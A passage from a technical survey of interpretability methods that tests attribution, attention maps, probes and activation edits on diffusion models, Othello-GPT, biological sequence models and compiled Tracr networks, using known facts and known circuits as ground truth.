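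In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing two layers was enough to alter style, objects or facts, such as who is president. In SD-XL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style, and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. Five raters compared 132 pairs of images across four models and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of cases. In DeepFloyd, the layers that mattered varied with the prompt. Facts about the British monarch depended on layers starting at layer 6, and facts about the US president on layers starting at layer 12.

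These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that cross-attention layers are mostly unimportant, because causal tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough to restore the style, while LocoGen tests whether a few layers are necessary for it. LocoGen also uses a matched prompt instead of noise, a choice that changed the results in Zhang and Nanda's tests on language models too.

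Basu and colleagues say that LocoGen measures a direct effect, while causal tracing measures an indirect one. But later layers and denoising steps can still respond to the change LocoGen makes, so the effect is not direct in the sense that McGrath and colleagues used for language models.

They also tried to locate a given style more precisely within these layers by measuring how much each neuron's activation differed between prompts with and without it. Switching off the 50 to 100 neurons with the largest differences, out of 1,280, removed the style, but image quality fell as they switched off more, probably because these neurons also carry other visual information.

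### Scoring individual weights

Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, went down to single weights with a method called Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD). Let $J$ be a score for how strongly a model expresses a concept, and $w_i$ one of its weights. Setting the weights in a set $S$ to zero changes each by $-w_i$, so the first-order estimate of the resulting drop in $J$ is

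$$J(w) - J(w_{S \leftarrow 0}) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}.$$

Each weight's attribution is its term in this sum. This is gradient times input, with a weight in place of a hidden unit. A hidden unit takes a new value for each image and step, but a weight stays the same, so setting a weight to zero affects every step and every prompt.

To avoid calculating gradients through the entire denoising process, Nguyen and colleagues chose a score that requires only single steps. They compared the noise $\Phi$ that the UNet predicts with the target prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $c_b$:

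$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x_t, t, \epsilon}\,\|\Phi(x_t, c_b, t) - \Phi(x_t, c, t)\|^2.$$

If $J$ is zero, the word "church" makes no difference to the prediction, so it cannot guide the model towards a church. The gradient passes only through the prediction with the target prompt. Scoring and editing the weights for one object takes about a minute. An alternative method learns the scores from random ablations, and its developers used 100,000 of them to explain a single prediction of an image classifier.

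To check the estimate, Nguyen and colleagues zeroed small random sets of weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the predicted and actual changes in $J$. They report a good correlation over 1,000 tests. But random sets contain mostly unimportant weights, and the estimate could be less accurate for the extreme weights that CAD selects.

They therefore also tested how the selected weights affect images. They zeroed the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores, spread across the rows of each weight matrix in the UNet's feed-forward layers. They then generated 500 images per class with the model and ran a separate image classifier on them. The table shows the share of images the classifier recognised.

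| Concept removed | Target class, before | Target class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 76.2% | 1.6% | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| Golf ball | 95.8% | 4.2% | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| Garbage truck | 85.6% | 3.8% | 77.4% | 63.7% |
| Average of ten classes | 78.2% | 1.8% | 78.2% | 71.2% |

Removing churches was quite selective, but removing garbage trucks also lowered the scores for the other classes by almost 14 percentage points, so some of the weights must be used for several concepts.

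The selectivity also depended on the type of layer. When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed weights in the self-attention layers instead, average recognition fell to 5.3% for the target class and 58.0% for the other classes. When they zeroed weights in the cross-attention layers, it fell to 25.4% and 42.3%. So the evidence that a few weights account for one concept comes mainly from the feed-forward layers.

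Some weights have negative attributions, which means that removing them should strengthen the concept. Nguyen and colleagues found these with a different score from the one they used for positive weights, so the two sets come from separate rankings. The score for negative weights is based on how well the model removes noise from five real photographs of the object. Zeroing the most negative weights raised recognition from 76.2% to 93.8% for churches and from 7.2% to 27.6% for cassette players.

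Increasing the negative weights instead of removing them shows the limits of a linear estimate. Multiplying them by 1.5 left recognition of the target class at about 78%, but multiplying them by 2 reduced it to 3.5%. If recognition changed linearly with the weights, the smaller increase would have had half the effect of the larger one. The linear estimate applies to $J$, which may change slightly with no visible effect before the object suddenly becomes unrecognisable.

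### Spread over layers and held in few weights

Basu and colleagues (2023) describe knowledge in the UNet as distributed, while Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it is localised. Both can be right. Suppose a network has ten layers with 1,000 weights each, and one weight in each layer is enough to produce a church. Restoring any one layer brings the church back, so causal tracing finds the church in all ten layers. But zeroing those ten weights, 0.1% of the total, removes it.

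The location of CAD's selected weights depends partly on the method. Nguyen and colleagues limited how many weights they could remove from each row of each matrix, so the selection had to include many layers. "Localised" here means few weights are needed, not that they are close together.

Causal tracing restores an entire layer's activations, which contain the results of earlier computation, whereas CAD removes weights in many layers at once. Removing these weights can stop the model from producing a church, but this doesn't show that they store all of the model's information about churches, because some might only pass on information stored elsewhere. To compare the methods more directly, one could zero CAD's selected weights in one layer at a time and then in groups of layers.

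### Attention maps as explanations

Attention maps require neither gradients nor interventions. At each cross-attention layer, the UNet calculates how strongly each patch of the image should draw on each word of the prompt. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarged these attention weights to the size of the image and added them up. For word $k$ at position $(x, y)$, the map is

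$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,\,i,\,h} F_{t,i,h,k}[x,y],$$

where $F$ is the enlarged attention weight at step $t$, layer $i$ and attention head $h$. They decided against gradients because these would require a backward pass for every pixel through all the steps. They also decided against perturbations, because even small ones produced very different images in their pilot experiments.

Tang and colleagues tested the maps on images that Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from 100 ordinary captions and 100 captions with swapped nouns. They outlined the objects by hand and measured how well the outlines matched the brightest parts of the maps, using average intersection over union (IoU) from 0 to 100. The table shows results for the ordinary captions, first for 80 common object classes and then for all the nouns.

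| Method | 80 classes | All nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 20.4 | 21.1 |
| STEGO, trained without labelled outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 |
| Attention maps | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained with labelled outlines | 78.6 | 71.6 |

The maps located objects much better than chance and better than STEGO, although STEGO had no access to the prompt. On the captions with swapped nouns, the maps scored 60.8 for the common classes, so they also worked for unusual combinations of objects. People rated the maps close to "good" for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and closer to "fair" for numbers and adverbs.

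These results, like the overlap scores in *GAN Dissection*, show that the maps match the objects, but they don't show that attention produced the objects. An attention weight determines how much of a word's value vector a patch receives. If that vector is close to zero, or later layers don't use it, the map can be bright even though the word has no effect. The sum also gives early and late steps equal weight. A map from a late step could outline a cat accurately after the prompt has stopped influencing whether the image contains one.

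The maps for adjectives often covered far more of the image than the object the adjective described. Tang and colleagues tested this case by keeping the layout fixed and changing only the adjective in the prompt. The whole image changed, which was consistent with the maps. Similar tests with nouns would show how far bright areas correspond to causal influence.

Adding up the attention maps from all heads may also hide differences between the heads. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead selects the heads that respond most strongly to a given concept.

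### Attribution paths in a diffusion transformer

Newer image models often replace the UNet with a transformer. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues traced how features influence each other in FLUX.1, whose early blocks process text and image in separate streams that interact through attention. They trained transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP block using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They then replaced the MLP blocks with them, added back the transcoders' errors, and fixed the attention weights and normalisation at their actual values.

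With the set of active features also fixed, this replacement model is linear. The contribution of an earlier feature $j$ to a later one is therefore

$$A_j = z_j \,(g^\top d_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation, $d_j$ the vector it adds to the residual stream, and $g$ the gradient of the later feature's input. This is gradient times input again, but it has no curvature error in the replacement model. In the original network, attention and normalisation can respond to an ablation, so the attributions may be wrong. Over 30 targets, they had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.69 with ablation effects in the original model, depending on how much computation Mazur and colleagues used.

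The attributions fit the earlier experiment on timing. Across 20 image features, the share of attribution from the text stream fell from 89.9% in the first step to 5.4% in the fourth. The shift was almost as large in FLUX.1[dev] but smaller in SD3.5-medium, where the text stream still supplied more than a third of the attribution at the end.

Tracing attribution paths can also reveal interventions that examining active features would not. On prompts about dogs, Mazur and colleagues found a feature with negative connections to cat features. Reversing this feature alone never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced only one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of images. This suggests that the two interventions interact, but the combined test also used weaker suppression, so it does not isolate the effect of the reversal.

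Mazur and colleagues ran a more controlled test on objects, such as stop signs, that the model tends to colour red even when the prompt specifies another colour. They suppressed a "red" feature together with three others, which they chose in different ways. Each row covers 240 images, which one person labelled without knowing the condition.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
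|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| "Red" feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| "Red" and three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the attribution paths | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The attribution paths beat simple co-activation by only 5.4 percentage points at producing the requested colour, a difference that was not statistically significant. Correlation was therefore a strong guide to which features would change the colour. The paths' clearer advantage was that they destroyed fewer objects.

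These interventions multiplied activations by −80, far outside their normal range, so they are weaker evidence about what the features do in an ordinary run. The paths are also incomplete. For image features, known features account for 46% of the total being explained, while error terms account for 30%. Each path explains only one feature at one step and does not explain why attention connects particular positions.

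### Choices that the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify a gender, but the image usually has to show one. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) investigated where a model makes such choices. They generated images from general prompts, labeled them with a classifier, and trained probes to predict the labels from each layer's activations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes were more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention.

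They suggest this is because the prompt contains no information about the choice, so it must come from the random starting noise. Self-attention could then combine weak cues in different parts of the image, such as hair and lipstick, into a consistent person. The probes alone cannot confirm this.

To test for a causal effect, Zaleska and colleagues added a multiple of each probe's direction to the activations, choosing at random which gender to steer towards. They then measured how far the resulting proportions were from the target. Without steering, the distance for gender was 0.564, equivalent to a split of about 90% to 10% if the target is an equal split. Steering after cross-attention reduced it to 0.365 (about 76% to 24%), while steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085 (about 56% to 44%). Steering after self-attention also worked better for age and race.

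Zaleska and colleagues retrained the layers instead of steering them, and their results were less consistent. Changing self-attention worked better for gender, but changing cross-attention worked better for age and race. The best layers to change therefore depend on the method, and they need not be the ones that normally determine the attribute.

The probes were still useful for selecting layers. In SD-XL, Zaleska and colleagues tried to steer 100 images of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers whose probes were most accurate succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the image much more.

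Zaleska and colleagues also argue that a model handles unprompted choices differently from explicit instructions. Probes could tell whether an image of a man came from "a photo of a person" or "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy (chance is 50%). For dark hair, accuracy was 89%. But the probes may only be detecting the difference in wording between the prompts. Directions learned from general and specific prompts also reduced gender bias almost equally well, with distances of 0.089 and 0.087. A stronger test would patch activations between two images with the same visible attribute, prompted in one but not the other, and check whether the same layers control it in both.

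## Testing explanations against known facts about the data

Nobody knows in advance which layers or weights make a diffusion model draw a church, so researchers can only compare an explanation with other explanations or with human judgement. But some generators produce data that follow exact rules. If a model generates moves in a board game, the rules determine which squares make a move legal, so researchers can check whether an explanation points to those squares. The segmenter's labels in the GAN studies serve a similar purpose, but they contain mistakes.

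This test assumes that the model uses the rules. A model might instead learn that almost any empty square is legal near the end of a game and pick one, which would usually be right. An accurate explanation would then mark only the empty square and fail a comparison with the rules. A mismatch can therefore mean that the method is wrong or that the model reaches its answers in another way. Agreement is better evidence, but a method with the rules built in could agree with them whatever the model does.

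### A model that receives only lists of moves

The best-studied example is Othello-GPT, introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must enclose a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, such as F4 or C5, without giving it the board, the colours or the rules.

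Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games from a set of about 140,000. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the random-game model and 5.17% for the championship model, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the model had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the model. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

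Linear probes trained to read each square's state (black, white or empty) from the model's activations were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but more than 25% of the time on the random network. For the championship model, the best nonlinear probe was wrong 9.4% of the time.

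### Changing one square in the activations

A probe can read information that the model does not use. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that the probe would report a different board, and checked whether the model's moves changed to match. If $x$ is the activation vector, $p_\theta$ the probe and $B'$ the board with one square altered, they repeatedly applied the step

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

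where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from $B'$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient here is a tool for finding the edit, and the evidence comes from running the edited model.

Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers bring in information about the original board from the activations at earlier moves. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations at the last move in one layer and repeated the edit after each later layer. Editing the last five layers worked best.

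They tested 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For each, they took the model's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. With the edit, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without it, they averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same altered boards.

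This result is stronger evidence than a successful patch along a direction that a search chose for its effect on the output. Li and colleagues trained the probe only to read the board, so nothing in its training favoured edits that would produce the right moves. The unreachable positions also rule out recall of similar games, since none of them occur in the training data.

### Latent saliency maps

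Li and colleagues used the same edits to explain individual moves. Their algorithm takes a board $B$ and a legal next move $p$, and gives every square a score:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability $p_0$ that it assigns to the move.
2. Choose a square $s$ and edit the activations so that the probe reports a different state for that square.
3. Let the model finish its computation and record the new probability $p_s$ of the same move.
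4. Give the square the score $S_s = p_0 - p_s$.
5. Restore the original activations and repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other square.

The result is a latent saliency map, a picture of the board in which a square has a higher score the more that changing it lowers the probability of the move. Each score is the effect of an intervention on hidden units, although the picture looks like an ordinary saliency map. The map is called "latent" because the board exists only in the activations, not in the input.

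Suppose Black wants to play C4. D4 and E4 hold white discs, F4 holds a black one, and G4 is empty. The table shows what the rules imply for each single change, first if C4 would enclose discs only in this row, and then if it would also enclose a white disc on C5 against a black one on C6.

| Change | Only the row | The row and the column |
|---|---|---|
| D4 becomes black | C4 is illegal | C4 is legal |
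| E4 becomes black | C4 is legal | C4 is legal |
| F4 becomes white | C4 is illegal | C4 is legal |

If the move is legal only because of this row, a correct map marks D4 and F4 but not E4, because a black disc on E4 would still enclose D4. A person who knows Othello might expect E4 to be marked too, since the move flips that disc. Li and colleagues found that their maps mark only the first of several flipped discs, and they describe this as slightly misaligned with how people understand the rule. But the map is correct, because it measures which changes would make the move illegal. An explanation must be tested against facts about the same thing it measures, or a correct map will look wrong.

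The second column of the table shows a more serious limitation. A move is legal if any one of eight lines has an opposing disc and a disc of the player's own colour at the end. If two lines both meet this condition, no single change makes the move illegal, so the map shows nothing important on either line. Ablating one of two units has the same problem when either unit is sufficient. Li and colleagues left this problem for future research.

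Using probabilities as the score also adds some noise. The model trained on random games spreads its probability almost evenly over the legal moves, so if there are ten, C4 has a probability of about 0.1. A square whose change makes C4 illegal therefore has a score of about 0.1. But if changing a square makes two other moves illegal, the probability of C4 rises to about 0.125, and that square has a score of about −0.025 even though it doesn't affect whether C4 is legal. Using the logit as the score would avoid most of this noise.

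### Random games and championship games

In the published examples, the maps for the model trained on random games have high scores on exactly the squares that make the move legal, and nearly always lower scores elsewhere. In the maps for the model trained on championship games, many other squares also have high scores. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. Any legal move is a good prediction in a random game, but predicting an expert's move requires strategy, which depends on the whole board.

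Only the maps for random games can be checked properly, because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal but not which are good. The extra bright squares in the championship maps could reflect strategy or a less accurate internal board. The championship probe gets almost one square in ten wrong, so an edit meant for one square may change others. One could test these explanations by flipping the same squares on a real board and using a strong Othello program to measure how much the value of the move changes.

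There is also direct evidence that the championship model does not rely consistently on a board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues (2024) found this model may predict a move after one sequence but not after another that leads to the same board. The model trained on random games did not have this problem.

### What gradients could show in Othello

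A gradient on Othello-GPT's input would assign importance to earlier moves, not to squares on the current board. A disc on F4 may have been placed by one player and flipped several times since, so its present colour depends on many moves. The model's vocabulary also has no moves for the four squares that are occupied when the game starts. D4 is one of these squares, so a map over moves could not mark it in the earlier example, even though C4 is legal only if D4 is white.

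Such a map could still be tested against a different fact, namely which earlier moves made a later one possible. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) give an example from the start of a real game in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. The third move is possible only because the first one flipped a particular disc, and the fourth depends on both the first and the second. They reconstructed exactly these links from the model's attention weights, using statistical tests of which moves are independent of each other. A gradient map over moves could be checked for the same links. But integrated gradients would need a baseline, and there is no neutral Othello move. Replacing a real move with another usually makes some later moves illegal.

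Gradients can also be calculated with respect to the internal board. Li and colleagues describe latent saliency maps as a generalisation of TCAV, a method that measures how a model's output changes along a direction representing a concept. If $v_s$ is the direction that changes square $s$, and $f_p(x)$ is the probability of the move, then a small edit of size $\alpha$ at one layer gives

$$S_s = f_p(x) - f_p(x + \alpha v_s) \approx -\alpha \, v_s \cdot \nabla f_p(x).$$

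The right-hand side is TCAV's directional derivative multiplied by the size of the edit. This is attribution patching applied to the board, so it saves the same computation and has the same weakness for large changes. Changing a disc from white to black is a large edit, and legality is all-or-nothing, so the gradient could easily miss the effect. It also would not solve the problem of several sufficient lines.

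Li and colleagues suggested comparing their maps with standard saliency maps from an Othello program that receives the actual board. Nobody appears to have published this comparison or the simpler one between edits and directional derivatives within Othello-GPT. Both comparisons would be fairly easy to make, because a short program can list the squares that make each move legal.

The closest work is on chess programs that receive the board as input. *Explain Your Move* (2019) introduced a saliency method called SARFA and compared it with two earlier methods, which highlighted several pieces unrelated to the move. SARFA's maps were more specific. For one queen move, SARFA marked a pawn that the queen would protect, but did not mark that pawn for the other two leading moves. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) found the gradient-based method GradCAM of limited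 use for chess, partly because its maps do not necessarily apply to the whole position. It also rejects perturbing the input, because it is unclear how to change a chess position while keeping it close to the original. These studies mostly judge maps by whether they make sense to a chess player, which is a weaker test than checking them against a rule that determines the right answer.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

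Li and colleagues concluded from the high error rates of linear probes that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the high error rates came from the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes with black and white labels.

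The same network predicts moves for both players. If it stores a disc as +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, a black disc is +1 before Black's moves and −1 before White's. No single threshold on that number separates black from white, although a nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the number with whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. We can know a fact about the data exactly and still express it in a form that the model does not use.

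The linear description also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at each layer instead of taking several steps of gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 without an edit. Removing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

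Even an accurate probe may owe much of its score to information that is easy to obtain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well simple summaries of the move list predict the board without working out any flips. Knowing which squares have been played, by whom and how long ago gives about 80% accuracy. Garg calls this the floor, and expresses a probe's accuracy as a share of what remains above it:

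$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

The linear probe for black and white was 74.5% accurate, which is below the floor and so is no evidence that the model computes flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 98.6% accurate, which covers 92% of the range between the floor and 100%. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white covered only 45% of that range, but it had less training data than the original. The 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would correspond to about 90%.

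### Linear latent saliency maps

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) made latent saliency maps with linear probes. They flipped one disc at a time in the activations of a single layer and recorded the change in the logit of a chosen move. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also applied the method to moves that were illegal on the actual board. Flips that would make an illegal move legal raised its logit, and flips that would make a legal move illegal lowered it. This checks the explanation in both directions, although they present the maps as qualitative examples.

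Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits to the board worked best at changing the model's predictions when made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, even though probes were close to their most accurate there. The earlier layers may already have used the board to choose the move, so this result does not mean that the board is irrelevant.

The weak effects late in the game may partly come from editing only one layer. When Nanda and colleagues edited several layers in positions after move 30, they reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

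Probes can read the board in the smallest models, but the models do not use it to choose moves. A model with one layer and one attention head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes on one-layer models were roughly 91% accurate, about the same as on the first layer of the full model. Yet editing the board in one-layer models did not change their moves in the expected way. A researcher who relied only on legal play and probe accuracy would have wrongly concluded that these models use the board to choose moves. A network with four layers and one head did use the board.

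### Where the model departs from the rules

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the premise of these tests into criteria for a world model. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to compute the state of the world from the network's activations. The same kind of function must not be able to compute it directly from the input, because then the network would not have learned it, or from the output, because then the task would have forced the network to represent it. The representation must also affect what the model does. They note that these conditions may hold only approximately, and cite studies of Othello-GPT as evidence that it combines an internal representation of the board with brittle heuristics.

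Nanda and colleagues found signs of such heuristics in the second half of the game. They compared the first layer at which probes read the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the model's leading moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the board was read correctly, and this became more common towards the end. It still happened when the probes only had to be correct on the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, the model may use a shortcut, such as detecting empty squares surrounded by certain discs. A saliency map that left out some of the squares required by the rules could then accurately describe how the model works.

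The model also assigns more probability to illegal moves as the game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the total, averaged over 1,000 games, rises to 7.1% at move 58. This measure is stricter than the 0.01% error rate, which counts only cases where the model's most likely move is illegal.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether models trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn something new. It fine-tuned the models on small sets of random outputs and examined their outputs for other games. A model that relies on the board should give the same output for two move lists that lead to the same position. The models did not do this consistently, although they had nearly always generated legal moves. This result is compatible with the editing experiments, which show that the board affects the next move, because a model can use a representation for one task without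 relying on it to learn another.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and reached a more favourable conclusion. When trained on all of the roughly 20 million random games, each model made an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to generate two moves in a row. A linear mapping also closely aligned the internal representations of different models, with similarities of 74–93% on random games when Yuan and Søgaard used matched examples. They consider this alignment stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide.

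However, the aligned models had been trained on only 20,000 games, and 24–38% of their moves in random games were still illegal. The models had evidently learned something in common, but it may have been patterns in the move lists rather than an accurate representation of the board. Alignment between models also does not show that any of them uses the shared information.

### Explaining a move by lines instead of squares

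In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) partly solve the problem of several sufficient lines. They trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the board state, the last move and the discs just flipped. Each path through the tree that ends in a high activation is a list of conditions that must all hold, for example that C4 is empty, D4 is theirs and E4 is mine. The neuron is active if any of these lists is satisfied, so its description has the same form as the rule for legal moves. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

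Singh and colleagues then tested these descriptions by ablation. For each square, they chose two three-square patterns, either of which would make a move there legal. They set the neurons matching the first pattern to zero and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the second. If the descriptions are right, the ablation should do much more harm in positions with the first pattern. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 16.

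| Effect of the ablation on the legal move | Matching pattern present | Only the other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons are therefore fairly specific to particular lines. A map that scores each square separately could not show this. But in almost two-thirds of cases the move kept more than 10% of its probability, so other neurons must also support it. The effects were less specific for squares next to the centre. Singh and colleagues point out that their trees are too shallow to capture long lists of conditions.

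Testing on a single game can only show whether an explanation fits that game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato's *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a family of games, each specified by a starting board, a rule for legal moves, and a rule for how each move changes the board. Researchers could train two models on games that differ in only one of these and check whether the explanations differ where the games do. If a method produced the same map for both models, the map would reflect something other than what the models had learned.

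### Proteins and DNA

Biological sequences have known structure that researchers did not design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and positions far apart in the chain can end up in contact. When one of these positions changes during evolution, the other often changes to compensate. RNA folds in a similar way, as specific pairs of nucleotides (the letters of its sequence) bind to each other. Language models trained to fill in missing letters of these sequences can learn which positions depend on each other, and researchers can compare these dependencies with folds known from other evidence.

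Researchers usually measure dependencies between positions by changing one letter and recording how the model's predictions change at every other position. Because this method intervenes on the input rather than on hidden units, it can show that a model uses a pairing but not which part of the network does so.

*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* applies a version called the categorical Jacobian to the protein model ESM-2. A Jacobian is normally a table of derivatives, but here the entries are the effects of complete substitutions. An earlier method predicted contacts from ESM-2's attention weights by training an additional component on known contacts. That component could learn what a contact looks like, so its success is weaker evidence of what ESM-2 itself had learned. The categorical Jacobian needs no training on known contacts.

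For DNA models, Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, replace the nucleotide at position $i$ with each of the three alternatives $a$ and record the change at position $j$. If $o_j(b)$ is the odds the model gives to nucleotide $b$ at that position, the dependency is

$$D_{ij} = \max_{a,\,b} \left| \log \frac{o_j(b \mid x_i \leftarrow a)}{o_j(b \mid x)} \right|.$$

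They checked these scores against the folds of 172 transfer RNAs from yeast. These short molecules have a well-known shape, in which nucleotides pair up along four arms. The larger of $D_{ij}$ and $D_{ji}$ for each pair of positions identified the known pairs almost perfectly. In one example, a T at position 1 pairs with an A at position 72. When they changed the T to an A, the model raised the odds of a T at position 72, which would restore the pairing.

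Tomaz da Silva and colleagues also tried a gradient-based version and one that masked the nucleotide instead of changing it. Both identified the known pairs less well than changing the nucleotide did, and the same was true for splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and rejoins RNA. These tests directly compare gradients and interventions against facts established independently of either, a comparison that is still missing for Othello. The result is plausible because no nucleotide is intermediate between an A and a T, so a gradient describes a small change that never occurs in the data. Masking removes a nucleotide without putting a conflicting one in its place, so it should change the model's prediction for the partner less.

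Gradients also lose their usual speed advantage here. Testing every substitution in a sequence of length $L$ takes $3L + 1$ forward passes, because each pass shows the effect of a substitution on every other position at once. A backward pass gives the effect of every position on a single output, so with four possible letters at each position, a full map of gradients would take up to $4L$ backward passes.

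Changing one letter at a time has the same weakness as changing one disc. In a long repeat of the same letters, the rest of the repeat is enough to predict any one of them, so a single change has little effect. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues use this to help distinguish repeats from the binding sites of regulatory proteins. Their model predicts both with confidence, but only the letters in binding sites depend strongly on each other. However, a weak dependency within a repeat would mislead someone who wants to know what the model relies on.

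Attention weights are another way of finding related positions. *The DNA dialect*, a review of DNA language models, notes that these weights can highlight interactions such as those between splice sites. But a transformer has many attention heads in many layers, so a map from any one head is incomplete. Changing the input measures the combined effect of the whole network.

These studies also show how to tell whether a mismatch comes from the model or the method. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues used their analysis of 14 models to identify weaknesses in several designs and training strategies. If a method recovers known folds from one model but not from another, the second model has probably not learned them. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the categorical Jacobian gave noisy results on RNA language models. A method that perturbs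 the letters' embeddings gave a clearer signal in the same models, so at least part of the noise came from the categorical Jacobian.

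## Testing explanations against known mechanisms inside the model

The rules of Othello determine which squares make a move legal, but not how a network computes this. If an explanation of a legal move omits one of these squares, the method may be wrong or the network may be using a shortcut. A stricter test uses a network whose internal computation is known in advance, because researchers either wrote it directly into the weights or trained the network until it carried out the computation they chose. If an explanation then identifies the wrong parts, the method is at fault.

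### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. For each position, a select-aggregate operation picks a set of positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. If three positions hold the values 10, 20 and 30, a position that selects the first two receives 15.

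One of their programs computes what share of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
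4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of all other variables.
6. Assemble the weight matrices.

The resulting network has a residual stream with 14 dimensions, of which 12 are for the input, one is for the marks and one is for the running share. It has two attention blocks and two MLP blocks, but the first attention block and the last MLP block do nothing, so a method that assigns importance to either of them is wrong.

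Compiled networks differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, their units rarely interact, and no two variables share a direction, so there is no superposition. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and still fail on an ordinary language model. Lindner and colleagues made some of their networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unneeded variables and stored less important ones in superposition, but the idle components remained.

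### Training a network to contain a chosen circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers with known circuits but more natural-looking weights. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the names task.

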